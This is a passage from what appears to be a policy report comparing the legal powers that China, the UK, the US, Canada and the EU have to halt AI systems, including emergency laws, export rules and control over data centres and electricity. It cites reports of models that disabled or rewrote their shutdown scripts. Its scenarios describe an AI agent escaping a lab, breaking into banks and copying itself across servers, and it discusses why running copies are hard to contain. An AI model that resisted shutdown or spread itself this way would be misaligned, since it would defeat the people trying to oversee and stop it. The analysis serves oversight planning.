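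If a foreign service breaks Chinese rules, the CAC tells other bodies to take "technical measures and other necessary measures", even if the company has no office in China. In practice, this can mean a network block, which has the same limits as the blocks on Grok.

### How registration helps the CAC

The CAC knows which companies to contact because many must register their AI services with it. Under the 2022 rules, a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people has ten working days after launch to file its name, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and other details. If the filing is complete, officials must register it within 30 working days and publish a filing number, which the company must display. The rules on synthetic media and generative AI extend this system to those services and also require security assessments.

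Registration is formally closer to a notification than a licence, but for public chatbots it became a form of prior approval. Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the public on 31 August 2023, two weeks after the Interim Measures took effect, once the authorities had cleared it. The CAC counted 302 registered generative AI services by the end of 2024. Apps that only call a registered model can use a simpler local process.

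Officials can cancel a registration if the company obtained it with false information. They must also cancel it once a serious violation has already led to the closure of the website or the loss of the company's business licence. The 2022 rules do not expressly require a service to stop when it loses its registration, but a company that continues without one is in breach and risks an order to correct or suspend.

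App stores also help enforce registration. The synthetic media rules require them to check an app's security assessment and filing, and to refuse, suspend or delist an app that breaks the rules. The CAC can therefore limit an app's spread even if its developer ignores an order. California's permits for driverless cars give the state a similar advantage, but its regulator looks mainly at road safety, while China's system grew out of the control of online information.

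### Emergency powers over networks

The National People's Congress' amended *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026), the amendment raised fines and widened the law's reach abroad. A new article on AI commits the state to supporting research and strengthening risk monitoring and security supervision, but it gives no official the power to stop a system.

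Article 57, on incidents, is more useful in an emergency. After a cybersecurity incident, the authorities must require network operators to take technical and "other necessary measures" to remove the danger and prevent further harm. "Network operator" includes anyone who owns or manages a network or provides a service on one, so the authorities could order an AI developer or its cloud host to act. The phrase "other necessary measures" is broad enough to cover switching off servers.

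If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory and broke into a bank's computers, Article 57 would apply. The Interim Measures might not, because the developer would never have offered the agent to the public. Article 57 would be much less useful if a model helped someone design a biological weapon, because the law defines cybersecurity in terms of stable networks and protected data.

Article 60 allows temporary restrictions on network communications in specified regions to protect national security and public order or to deal with a major public security emergency. The State Council, China's cabinet, must approve them. Before this law existed, China cut off most internet access in Xinjiang for about ten months after riots in July 2009. A regional restriction could cut off a data centre and everyone around it from the network.

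If a cyber incident leads to a wider emergency, the Cybersecurity Law refers officials to the Emergency Response Law, which China revised in 2024. That law lets governments respond to an accident by restricting the use of equipment and facilities and halting business activities that could make the harm worse. In a public security emergency, they can control equipment and the electricity supply within a specified area. These provisions do not mention AI, but they could apply to a data centre.

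The government also revised its national emergency plan in February 2025 and included AI safety among the risks it covers. The plan sets out what officials should prepare for, but their powers over companies still come from legislation. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) argues that China already has a foundation for handling such risks because it has had a unified system of emergency plans and institutions since the early 2000s. That system helps officials coordinate, but it does not specify which servers to switch off or how to establish that a model is safe to restart.

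### What the AI safety frameworks add

China's AI Safety Governance Frameworks come from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. Version 2.0, released in September 2025, added the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says many of China's leading AI experts, including some at Alibaba and Huawei, worked on version 2.0, and suggests it may inform later policy.

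Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) calls for risk-warning and emergency-response systems that keep AI under human control. It cites reports of models that disabled or rewrote a shutdown script after users told them to stop, and warns that this makes AI harder to interrupt. It also notes that nobody can apply a fix to every copy of an open-source model.

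Under version 3.0 of the framework, companies should prepare for emergencies by having internal procedures for detecting, locating and dealing with problems, according to CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). The framework is guidance, so a company does not break the law merely by ignoring it. But Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar, told CCTV News in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can use it as a yardstick when supervising companies.

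In May 2026, the CAC and other agencies issued joint guidelines specifically on AI agents. The guidelines require developers to improve their ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour, The Straits Times reported. An official order to stop an agent would still need a basis in one of the laws or rules above.

### Which services have the authorities stopped?

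The known cases mostly involve content, missing registration or misuse of people's images and voices. In August 2023, shortly before the Interim Measures took effect, Apple removed more than 100 apps offering services like ChatGPT from its Chinese app store. In its notices to developers, Apple referred to China's licensing requirements.

Local offices of the CAC have acted against small companies. In 2024, the office in Jiulongpo, a district of Chongqing, found that an AI writing website had generated prohibited information. It issued a warning, ordered the company to improve its content checks, and suspended the writing function and website updates for 15 days. Another Chongqing office, in Nanchuan, told a company to stop offering access to ChatGPT without the required security assessment.

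The CAC launched a national campaign against the misuse of AI in April 2025. That June, it reported that it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and agents, and removed over 960,000 pieces of illegal or harmful content. The campaign's targets included unregistered services, tools for making fake nude images, and voice cloning without consent. The 3,500 figure does not show how many products the CAC suspended or for how long, and a minor correction may count the same as a permanent removal.

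Some of these cases concerned safety in a broad sense, since fake nude images and cloned voices can seriously hurt people, but none concerned a model's ability to help with weapons or escape human control. The Cybersecurity Law also penalises failures to remove prohibited content more severely than security flaws. A company that fails to remove prohibited information can lose its app or business licence, while one that leaves a security flaw in its product uncorrected faces fines of at most 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million). The article on such flaws does not provide for closing the service.

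No one can tell from public information how often the authorities have stopped an AI service on safety grounds. They publish some decisions as warnings to others, and those are not a representative sample. Officials can also summon a company's managers and get the company to make changes without a formal penalty.

The case of Didi, a ride-hailing company, shows how much information the authorities can withhold. In July 2021, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) stopped Didi from registering new users and ordered its main app off the app stores. A year later, the CAC fined the company about 8 billion yuan for misusing personal data and other violations, but declined to publish its findings on national security. The ban on new users lasted eighteen months, until January 2023.

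### How a company can object

Under the Administrative Penalty Law, the authorities must tell a company what penalty they propose and why, and consider its defence, before they decide. If they propose to stop its business or revoke a licence, the company can also demand a hearing, but must ask within five days. After the decision, it normally has 60 days to seek an administrative review or six months to sue. Neither step automatically pauses the order. If a central government department made the decision, the same department carries out the review.

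These protections are less certain for a suspension under the synthetic media rules, because officials can impose one in response to a risk, even if the company has not broken a rule. They could argue that such a suspension is not a penalty and so needs no hearing. A foreign company is in an even weaker position, because the Interim Measures do not require the CAC to notify it before or after a block. Even a Chinese company with a good case has a strong reason not to sue, because it will need the CAC's cooperation to register its next product.

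| Feature | Algorithm rules | Synthetic media rules | Generative AI measures | Cybersecurity Law, Article 57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A serious breach or refusal to correct one | A larger information security risk | A serious breach or refusal to correct one | A cybersecurity incident |
| Decision-maker | CAC or another competent authority | CAC or another competent authority | The competent authority | Not named in the article |
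| Addressee | The service's provider | The provider and its technical supporters | The provider, including one that supplies other firms | Network operators |
| Permitted measure | Suspend information updates | Suspend updates, registration or related services | Suspend the service | Any necessary measure |
| Hearing | A chance to respond before a penalty | None stated | A chance to respond before a penalty | None stated |
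| Restart | No stated test | Removal of the threat, with no stated test | No stated test | No stated test |

### The plan for a national AI law

China has no unified national AI law. In July 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised to speed up work on one, according to ITHome's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the commission, announced faster work on a "basic, comprehensive" law, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Wang also promised legislation on data, computing power and algorithms, as well as safety standards that cover an AI system's whole life cycle.

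The Chinese news site ifeng added that the government plans regulatory sandboxes, where firms can try out new products under supervision, and transition periods for companies. Developers and operators would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Neither report mentions a new power to halt AI systems.

Life-cycle standards could close the largest gap in the present rules if they bind developers before release. A developer might then have to report a dangerous capability while the model is still in the laboratory, before the developer is ready to register a public service. To stop development at that stage, the authorities would also need a power that does not depend on a public service or a cyber incident.

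## Could general emergency laws be used to halt AI?

Like China, many countries have general emergency laws, which legislators wrote with floods, wars and shortages in mind. The British law gives ministers a fairly clear power to order a halt. The US federal laws are much better suited to foreign threats and supply shortages than to a dangerous AI model built domestically.

### The UK's Civil Contingencies Act, clause by clause

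After a fuel crisis and severe floods in 2000 and an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in 2001, the British government concluded that its emergency legislation was out of date, according to the Civil Contingencies Secretariat's official guide to the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*. Part 2 of the Act lets the government make emergency regulations, which are temporary laws that can take effect before Parliament votes on them.

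Section 19 defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or as war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the UK's security. A threat to human welfare counts only if it may cause one of eight listed harms, which include loss of life, damage to property, and disruption of health services, communications or the supply of money or energy. The harm can be unintentional, and the event can happen outside the UK.

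Under section 20, the monarch makes the regulations on ministers' advice. A senior minister can make them alone if waiting for the monarch would cause serious delay. Section 21 sets three conditions: an emergency has occurred or is about to occur, the regulations are necessary to deal with it, and the need is urgent. Ministers can act when another law covers the problem, but only if relying on that law would risk serious delay or the law "might be insufficiently effective".

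Section 22 allows regulations to do anything that an Act of Parliament could do. They can prohibit an activity, require a person to act, let officials give orders orally, and provide for the confiscation or destruction of property, with or without compensation. Section 23 requires each provision to be appropriate and proportionate to the emergency. It also prevents regulations from banning strikes, imposing military service or amending the Human Rights Act, and caps the penalty for disobedience at three months in prison or a fine.

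The regulations lapse after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones. A minister must lay them before Parliament as soon as is reasonably practicable, and they lapse unless both Houses approve them within seven days. Parliament can also amend or cancel them. Courts can strike them down for breaching human rights, because section 30 treats them as secondary legislation.

### A spreading model and a developer that refuses to act

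Suppose a London company's AI model has copied itself onto the servers of several British firms, and each copy is searching for more machines to run on. Payments have slowed at two banks, and a hospital group has lost access to patient records. The company doubts its model is responsible and declines to shut it down.

This would almost certainly be an emergency under section 19, because the model is disrupting health services and the supply of money. If the copies had only used up spare computing power, ministers would have a much weaker case. They could cite a risk of disrupted communications, but would still have to believe that serious damage was likely enough to count as a threat.

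Ministers would also have to explain why they needed new regulations. They could suspend a network under the Communications Act, but that would disconnect the hospitals and banks they were trying to protect. A proposed amendment on data centres would give them a more precise power, but until Parliament passes it, they can reasonably argue that existing law might not be effective enough.

The regulations could then order the developer to stop running the model, require data centres to disconnect the machines it uses, and require firms with infected servers to isolate them. An order that named the model and the affected machines would probably be proportionate. Shutting down every data centre in London would be much harder to justify while officials could still identify the copies of the model.

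A minister could sign the regulations on the first day and lay them before Parliament on the second. They would then lapse at the end of the eighth day unless both Houses had approved them. A rich developer might accept the fine and keep operating, but the regulations could also let officials take control of its servers.

The Act sets no test for restarting a model. If ministers did nothing more, the developer could lawfully switch it back on when the regulations lapse after 30 days. Deletion would be permanent, however, because under section 26 the lapse does not undo what officials have already done. The regulations should therefore require the developer to keep a secure copy of the weights.

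If the developer were in California, ministers could still remove the model from British computers, but they would need US help to stop the original.

It is also less certain that the Act covers a model that has not yet hurt anyone. Suppose tests show a public chatbot can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Ministers could argue that the emergency has already begun, because section 19 covers a "situation" that threatens serious damage. An opponent would reply that this reading makes almost any dangerous technology a permanent emergency. The ministers' argument fits the wording, but a court would expect strong evidence that the need was urgent.

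No government had made emergency regulations under Part 2 before COVID-19, and ministers responded to the pandemic with public health law and a new Coronavirus Act instead. Courts could therefore have to interpret these clauses for the first time in a case about AI.

### Foreign threats and the US President's economic powers

The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets the procedure for declaring an emergency, which lets the President use powers in other statutes. The Act itself gives the President no power to halt anything. An emergency ends after a year unless the President renews it, and many Presidents do. An emergency declared in 1979 over the Iranian hostage crisis is still in force.

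Presidents who declare an emergency most often use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). It was the only or main statute in 65 of 71 declared emergencies, according to the Institute for Law & AI's 2024 legal memo *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*. Congress wrote it for sanctions against foreign governments, companies and individuals. The United States Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* lets the President "block", "prohibit" or "regulate" transactions. A deliberate violation can lead to 20 years in prison.

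IEEPA applies only if the threat comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States and the order concerns property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. A Chinese company's chatbot could meet both conditions. A model that escaped from a laboratory in San Francisco would probably not meet the first condition. If foreign hackers were using an American model, the President could declare an emergency and ban sales to foreigners, but it is unclear whether the order could stop the company from serving Americans.

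The government has already used an IEEPA emergency as the basis for a proposed AI rule. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed making US cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report deals that could help train a model for cyberattacks. As the Institute for Law & AI explains, the department relied on an emergency President Obama declared in 2015 over foreign hacking. The rule would have helped officials find a dangerous training run, but it would not have ordered anyone to stop one.

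#### The exemption for informational materials

IEEPA does not let the President regulate or prohibit the import or export of "information or informational materials", even indirectly. Congress added this exemption in 1988 and rewrote it in 1994, according to notes to the statute on CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces US trade law. The 1994 version applies "regardless of format or medium of transmission", and its examples include films, photographs and news feeds.

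In 2020, two federal judges relied on IEEPA's exemption for informational materials when they blocked the first Trump administration's attempt to ban TikTok under the act. TikTok users exchange videos, which closely resemble the films that the exemption lists. A chatbot's written answers also look like informational materials, so a developer could make the same argument against an order that cut off foreign users.

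The Institute for Law & AI considers it unsettled whether the exemption covers sending model weights abroad. A developer could argue that a weights file is information in digital form. The government could answer that nobody reads weights and that they work more like an engine part, because they control what a computer does. This argument is stronger for weights than for a model's written answers. It would also be strong for an agent that breaks into computers, because the agent acts on a system and doesn't just inform its user.

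The exemption does not cover exports that the government controls to prevent weapons proliferation or terrorism. Officials could try to place a model in that category, but they would then also need export control law, which they used on its own in June 2026.

### The Defense Production Act and the difference between making and stopping

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to supply the Korean War. Its definition of national defence now includes protecting critical infrastructure and preparing for emergencies, so responding to a severe AI-enabled cyberattack could qualify. The President can use the Act without declaring a national emergency.

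The Act's main powers concern supply. The President can require a company to fill a government order before its other orders, and can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" to promote national defence. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, officials required companies to produce masks and ventilators on a government timetable.

Under the Defense Production Act, an order to supply something the government needs is easier to justify than an order to stop a model, because it follows the Act's wording and decades of practice. An order to stop a model would have to rely on the word "allocate", which describes sharing out resources. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, notes that the government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, when it rationed aluminium and copper between military and civilian producers.

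That history gives the government a reasonable argument that allocation can include restriction, since a factory denied copper had to stop work. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that officials could allocate scarce chips only to developers that met safety conditions, or order the others to prioritise different work over dangerous models. It calls either approach unprecedentedly aggressive. Both also depend on the resources having a better use for national defence. Using the Act only to shut down a model, with no other use for its chips, would stretch it much further.

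In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic supply its Claude model for military purposes that the company opposed. Dodge, an expert quoted in the Air Force Times article *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, said the government had never used the Act to make a manufacturer supply a product it considered unsafe. The government could therefore, at least in theory, use the Act to push a developer to release a model with fewer safeguards.

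The original Act gave the government a broader power to requisition property, which might have let it take over a data centre. Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Most of the Act's remaining powers are also temporary, and they lapsed for several weeks in late 2025. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), the text for a stopgap law, moved their next expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported that the stopgap became law in early September. A pending bill would extend the Act by five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

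### How US courts read emergency powers

In April 1952, President Truman ordered the government to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. No statute authorised the seizure, and Congress had rejected such a power when it wrote a labour law in 1947. The Defense Production Act contained a procedure for taking property at the time, but the government had considered it too slow.

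Courts now usually analyse such cases using Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. The President's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has opposed it. Today, a President who shut down a developer's servers without a statute authorising it would probably be in the uncertain category. If Congress voted down a bill to allow such a shutdown, the President's position would be much closer to Truman's.

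In February 2026, the US Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA's power to "regulate" imports did not allow President Trump to impose tariffs. The statute lists nine actions, none of them taxation, and the Court would not read so large a power into one general word. Three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which a President needs clear authority from Congress for a decision of great economic or political importance. They rejected the government's request for an exception for emergency statutes, quoting Justice Robert Jackson's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies".

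The ruling affects the two statutes differently. IEEPA expressly includes the word "prohibit", and the dissent, quoted in The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Tariffs Core to Trump Economic Agenda*, noted that nobody disputed the President's power to impose a total embargo. A ban on a foreign AI service would therefore have a firmer legal basis than the tariffs did, apart from the informational materials exemption. A nationwide halt based on "allocate" would have the same weakness as the tariffs, because it would rest a huge power on a general word that no President had used that way.

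### State governors

A governor can use state emergency powers without a foreign threat. California's Emergency Services Act covers conditions of disaster or "extreme peril" to people and property, including those caused by cyberterrorism. During an emergency, the governor can exercise all of the state's police power, meaning its general authority to protect health and safety, and can take over private property if the state pays for it. California matters more than most states because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters there.

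Governors closed thousands of businesses during the pandemic, so they have far more experience with shutdown orders than Presidents do. Courts disagreed about the extent of governors' powers. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that one of the laws behind the governor's orders gave away too much legislative power. In 2021, a California appeals court upheld the broad authority of that state's governor. States of emergency in California have no fixed expiry date, and the one for COVID-19 lasted almost three years.

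California's governor could order a San Francisco developer to stop running a model. California's police could not enforce the order at servers in Virginia or Canada, and the developer would probably argue that one state cannot shut down a service for the whole country. The order might still hold for a few days while a court considered that argument, which could be long enough to contain an attack.

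### Canada and the European Union

Canada's Emergencies Act allows emergency measures only if no other Canadian law can deal with the situation effectively. This is stricter than the British test, which requires only that existing law might be inadequate. The Act gives the government different powers for each of four types of emergency. An accident with an AI model might count as a public welfare emergency, in which the cabinet can requisition property for up to 90 days. The powers for this type don't include a general power to ban an activity, so officials might have to take over the servers to switch the model off.

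The government has used the Act's emergency powers only once so far, in February 2022, against protests by truckers and their supporters in Ottawa and at border crossings. It banned some gatherings and had banks freeze protesters' accounts, then ended the emergency after nine days. A public inquiry concluded that the government had met the legal threshold for using the Act. The Federal Court disagreed in January 2024, finding that the decision was unreasonable and some measures violated constitutional rights. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld that ruling in January 2026.

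The dispute shows that an AI case would depend heavily on the government's record of what else it had tried. A minister would be in a much better position if they had already asked the developer to stop and checked whether ordinary powers would work. The ruling also came almost two years after the measures had ended, so a developer that won in court could already have lost its customers.

The EU's Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, which has applied since May 2026, is meant to keep goods, services and workers moving in a crisis, which is almost the opposite of a halt. The EU wrote it after countries closed their borders and blocked exports of medical supplies during the pandemic, and it limits national restrictions on such movement. Once the Council of the EU has declared an emergency, the Commission can also ask companies for information and invite them to give priority to orders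 for essential goods. The Act could help Europe replace computers after an AI-enabled attack, but the power to withdraw the AI model used in the attack would have to come from another law.

| Feature | UK Civil Contingencies Act | IEEPA | Defense Production Act | California's emergency law | Canada's Emergencies Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Threat of serious damage, and an urgent need | Extraordinary threat largely from abroad | Needs of national defence | Disaster or extreme peril | National emergency that other laws cannot handle |
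| Decision-maker | Monarch on advice, or a senior minister | President | President or an agency | Governor | Federal cabinet |
| Addressee | Anyone in the UK | Anyone under US jurisdiction | Companies and holders of resources | People and businesses in the state | Depends on the type of emergency |
| Permitted measure | Almost anything a statute could do | Block or prohibit foreign-linked transactions | Prioritise orders and allocate resources | Police powers and use of property | Depends on the type; includes requisition |
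| Hearing | None required beforehand | None required beforehand | None required beforehand | None required beforehand | None required beforehand |
| Restart | Lapse after 30 days, or sooner without Parliament's approval | End of the emergency, which the President can renew yearly | No set test | End of the emergency, with no fixed date | Lapse after 30 to 120 days, unless extended |

### Should governments rely on these laws?

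The main argument for emergency laws is that they already exist and cover dangers that legislators did not foresee. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a paper from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, treats the Defense Production Act as one of the most important potential tools for governing AI. It recommends keeping the allocation power for emergencies and having Congress update the Act. The Institute for Law & AI is more cautious. It thinks existing powers could achieve parts of an oversight system while Congress considers new legislation, but cannot replace such a system.

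Critics worry most about abuse. After Hegseth threatened Anthropic, Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Congress had not passed the Defense Production Act to help officials "extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Grabow (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in *The Defense Production Act* that Presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for intervening in the economy. Rozenshtein wants Congress itself to set the rules for military AI, and points out that a threat can change a company's behaviour even if the government would lose in court.

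The critics are right about the US federal statutes. Lawyers would have to spend the first hours of a crisis linking a domestic accident to a foreign threat or describing a shutdown as an allocation of resources, and a judge might reject either argument within days. Britain's Act has better safeguards and a much clearer power to order a halt, but officials would have to write the regulations during the crisis. They could prepare by drafting a version now, with blanks for the model and the machines, and by practising with the data centres that would have to carry it out.

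## Can a government cut off the computing power?

British ministers would need the help of data centres to carry out an emergency order against a spreading model, and many other plans for halting AI depend on whoever controls the chips. Regulators are interested in computing power because training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips in a few places, and a handful of companies own most of those chips. But most current laws only let officials withhold chips or ration electricity, which would rarely stop a particular model within hours.

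### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI. The wider cloud market, which includes ordinary data storage and business computing, is also concentrated. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reported that Amazon had 26% of that market in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%.

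The companies that own the chips often don't build the models. The table combines estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) with ownership information from its *AI Chip Owners*. The table gives capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Developer | Estimated capacity in use, December 2025 | Main owners of the chips |
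|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | SpaceX |

These figures are rough, and Google DeepMind's true capacity could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. But they show that a government trying to stop OpenAI through its suppliers would have to deal with several companies instead of just OpenAI. Control over compute therefore matters most when the developer refuses to act or somebody else is running the model.

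The largest sites are easy to find. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) identifies them from satellite images, building permits and company announcements. The largest in November 2026 was the New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for Anthropic. Its computers could draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

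### Why training is easier to stop than inference

A large training run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the chips constantly exchange results over very fast connections. Epoch AI projected that, if the trend continued, the largest run two years later would use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025. Very few companies could host a run of that size, and it would be hard to hide.

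Developers regularly save a copy of the partly trained model, called a checkpoint, so they can resume a stopped run on other chips. An order to cut off computing power would therefore delay training until the developer found enough chips elsewhere. Developers are also learning to spread a run over several sites, so closing one building may only slow it down. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes training across multiple buildings and campuses as a growing focus for the industry.

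Inference is much harder to contain because each copy of a model can run independently on a few servers. If a data centre fails, the developer's software can send users' requests to another one. The 29% of capacity that the five biggest owners don't hold is more than enough to run a dangerous model. Even in the five biggest owners' data centres, a few dozen chips would be hard to notice among hundreds of thousands.

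### Cloud providers and the export of computing power

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a customer identification rule for cloud companies that would have given it a power close to a halt order. After an investigation, Commerce could have barred a foreign customer, or customers in a particular country, from holding cloud accounts. Commerce had not finalized the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the rule's requirement to report AI training.

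Customer checks are again a condition of some chip exports. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, a buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access to the chips. The exporter must also list remote users from China, Russia and six other places when it applies for a licence.

#### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would close the gap in export law that made the June 2026 order against Anthropic so open to dispute. Foreign entities would need a Commerce Department licence to use controlled technology through a cloud network, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026). The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, and the Senate referred it to its banking committee (The Lobby, *Remote Access Security Act*). Two Republican and two Democratic senators had introduced a companion bill in December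 2025. If the Senate does not pass either version before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the legislation.

The bill could turn a licensing system into something close to an emergency power. If remote access needed a licence, an is-informed letter could force a cloud company to cut off a named foreign customer the same day. The government could not use such a letter to cut off an American customer using American servers.

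#### The rule of November 2026

The US Commerce Department acted without waiting for the bill. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence for anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips abroad knowing that they will be used by data centres that supply "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* gives the example of Megaspeed, which bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for data centres in Southeast Asia and sold the computing capacity to Chinese technology companies.

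The threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800 and the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. OpenAI was using about 2,300 times as many at the end of 2025, so the rule covers much more than frontier training runs, although it exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work between connected sites.

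The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials consider the risk of diversion there unusually high. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) notes that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if they file monthly reports.

The rule controls the delivery and use of the chips and does not treat each remote session as an export. The law firm Wiley points out in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the rule narrows Commerce's long-standing position on remote access without fully reversing it. That makes it easier to defend than the June order. But installing chips in Virginia is not an export, so the rule probably doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting them there, whereas the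 Remote Access Security Act would.

Commerce can refuse a licence under this rule, but cannot order a data centre to switch off a model. Operators that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". A data centre that ignored the deadline might lose its next shipment of chips while its existing ones kept running. Commerce's May 2026 guidance on earlier chip controls likewise said that "bona fide" data centre operators did not have to stop using the chips they had, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

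The November rule also removed the export classification for AI model weights, which came from a Biden-era rule that the government never enforced. An official who wanted to stop a company from sending weights abroad would now need another legal basis, such as an is-informed letter.

### Data centres under UK and EU security law

Cybersecurity law applies directly to data centres, but it mostly concerns how well operators protect their own systems. The EU's NIS2 Directive covers cloud and data centre companies, and lets national authorities give the larger ones binding instructions to prevent or remedy an incident, meaning an event that compromises data or computer services. Authorities must normally hear the company's views first, but can skip this step when waiting would hinder an immediate response.

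If an AI agent on rented servers in Frankfurt broke into the data centre's own management system, an instruction to isolate those servers would fit NIS2 well. If the agent attacked only other companies, the data centre could argue that its own services were secure and the incident was happening elsewhere. Like China's Cybersecurity Law, NIS2 would be of little use against a model that helped someone design a biological weapon. NIS2 also lets authorities have a company's authorisation suspended when milder measures fail, but this would do little to a data centre that never needed one.

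The UK made data centres part of its critical national infrastructure in September 2024, which brought them closer government support but gave ministers no new power to close them. Under regulations from 2018, the Information Commissioner can require a cloud company to correct security failings. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would extend these regulations to large data centres and let ministers issue directions on national security grounds. A proposed amendment on data centres would deal with AI emergencies more explicitly.

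### Cutting the electricity

Texas has the clearest rule on disconnecting data centres. Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, applies to customers that draw at least 75 MW, which includes most new AI campuses. Those connecting after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut them off when the grid operator, ERCOT, orders emergency power cuts. Earlier in a shortage, ERCOT can also tell some large customers to reduce their use or switch to their own generators.

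ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, can have a data centre disconnected within minutes, but only to protect the grid, not because of what its computers are doing. The law also lets the computers keep running on backup generators, since they then no longer draw power from the grid. Most large sites store enough diesel for a day or more, and some AI companies have built gas turbines next to their data centres.

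Federal emergency powers also prioritise the electricity supply. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary order companies to generate, deliver or transmit power in an emergency. In January 2026, during a severe winter storm, the Energy Department used it to make data centres' backup generators available to the Texas grid. Under such an order, a data centre switches from the grid to its own generators, and its models keep running.

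Section 215A of the same act suits an AI-enabled attack better. If the President declares that a cyberattack or physical attack threatens the grid, the Energy Secretary can order emergency measures without notice or a hearing. The orders last up to 15 days, and the Secretary can renew them if the President finds that the emergency continues. An order to disconnect a data centre would be defensible if an AI agent were attacking power stations from it, but not if the agent were attacking banks, because the section protects only the electricity system.

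| Feature | Commerce's November rule | Remote Access Security Act (bill) | NIS2 instruction | Texas SB 6 | Federal Power Act, section 215A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Significant computing power for companies from listed countries | Foreign remote use of controlled technology | A security failing or incident | An electricity shortage | An attack on the grid, or an imminent danger of one |
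| Decision-maker | Commerce | Commerce | National cybersecurity authority | ERCOT | Energy Secretary, after the President's declaration |
| Addressee | Chip exporters and data centre operators | Companies that provide access | Cloud and data centre companies | Utilities and large customers | Owners, operators and users of critical grid equipment |
| Permitted measure | Refusal of a licence | Refusal of a licence | Binding instructions, at once if urgent | Immediate disconnection | Immediate emergency measures |
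| Hearing | Through the licence application | Through the licence application | Before the measure, unless urgent | None beforehand | None required beforehand |
| Restart | A licence | A licence | Correction of the problem | End of the shortage | Expiry or withdrawal of the order |

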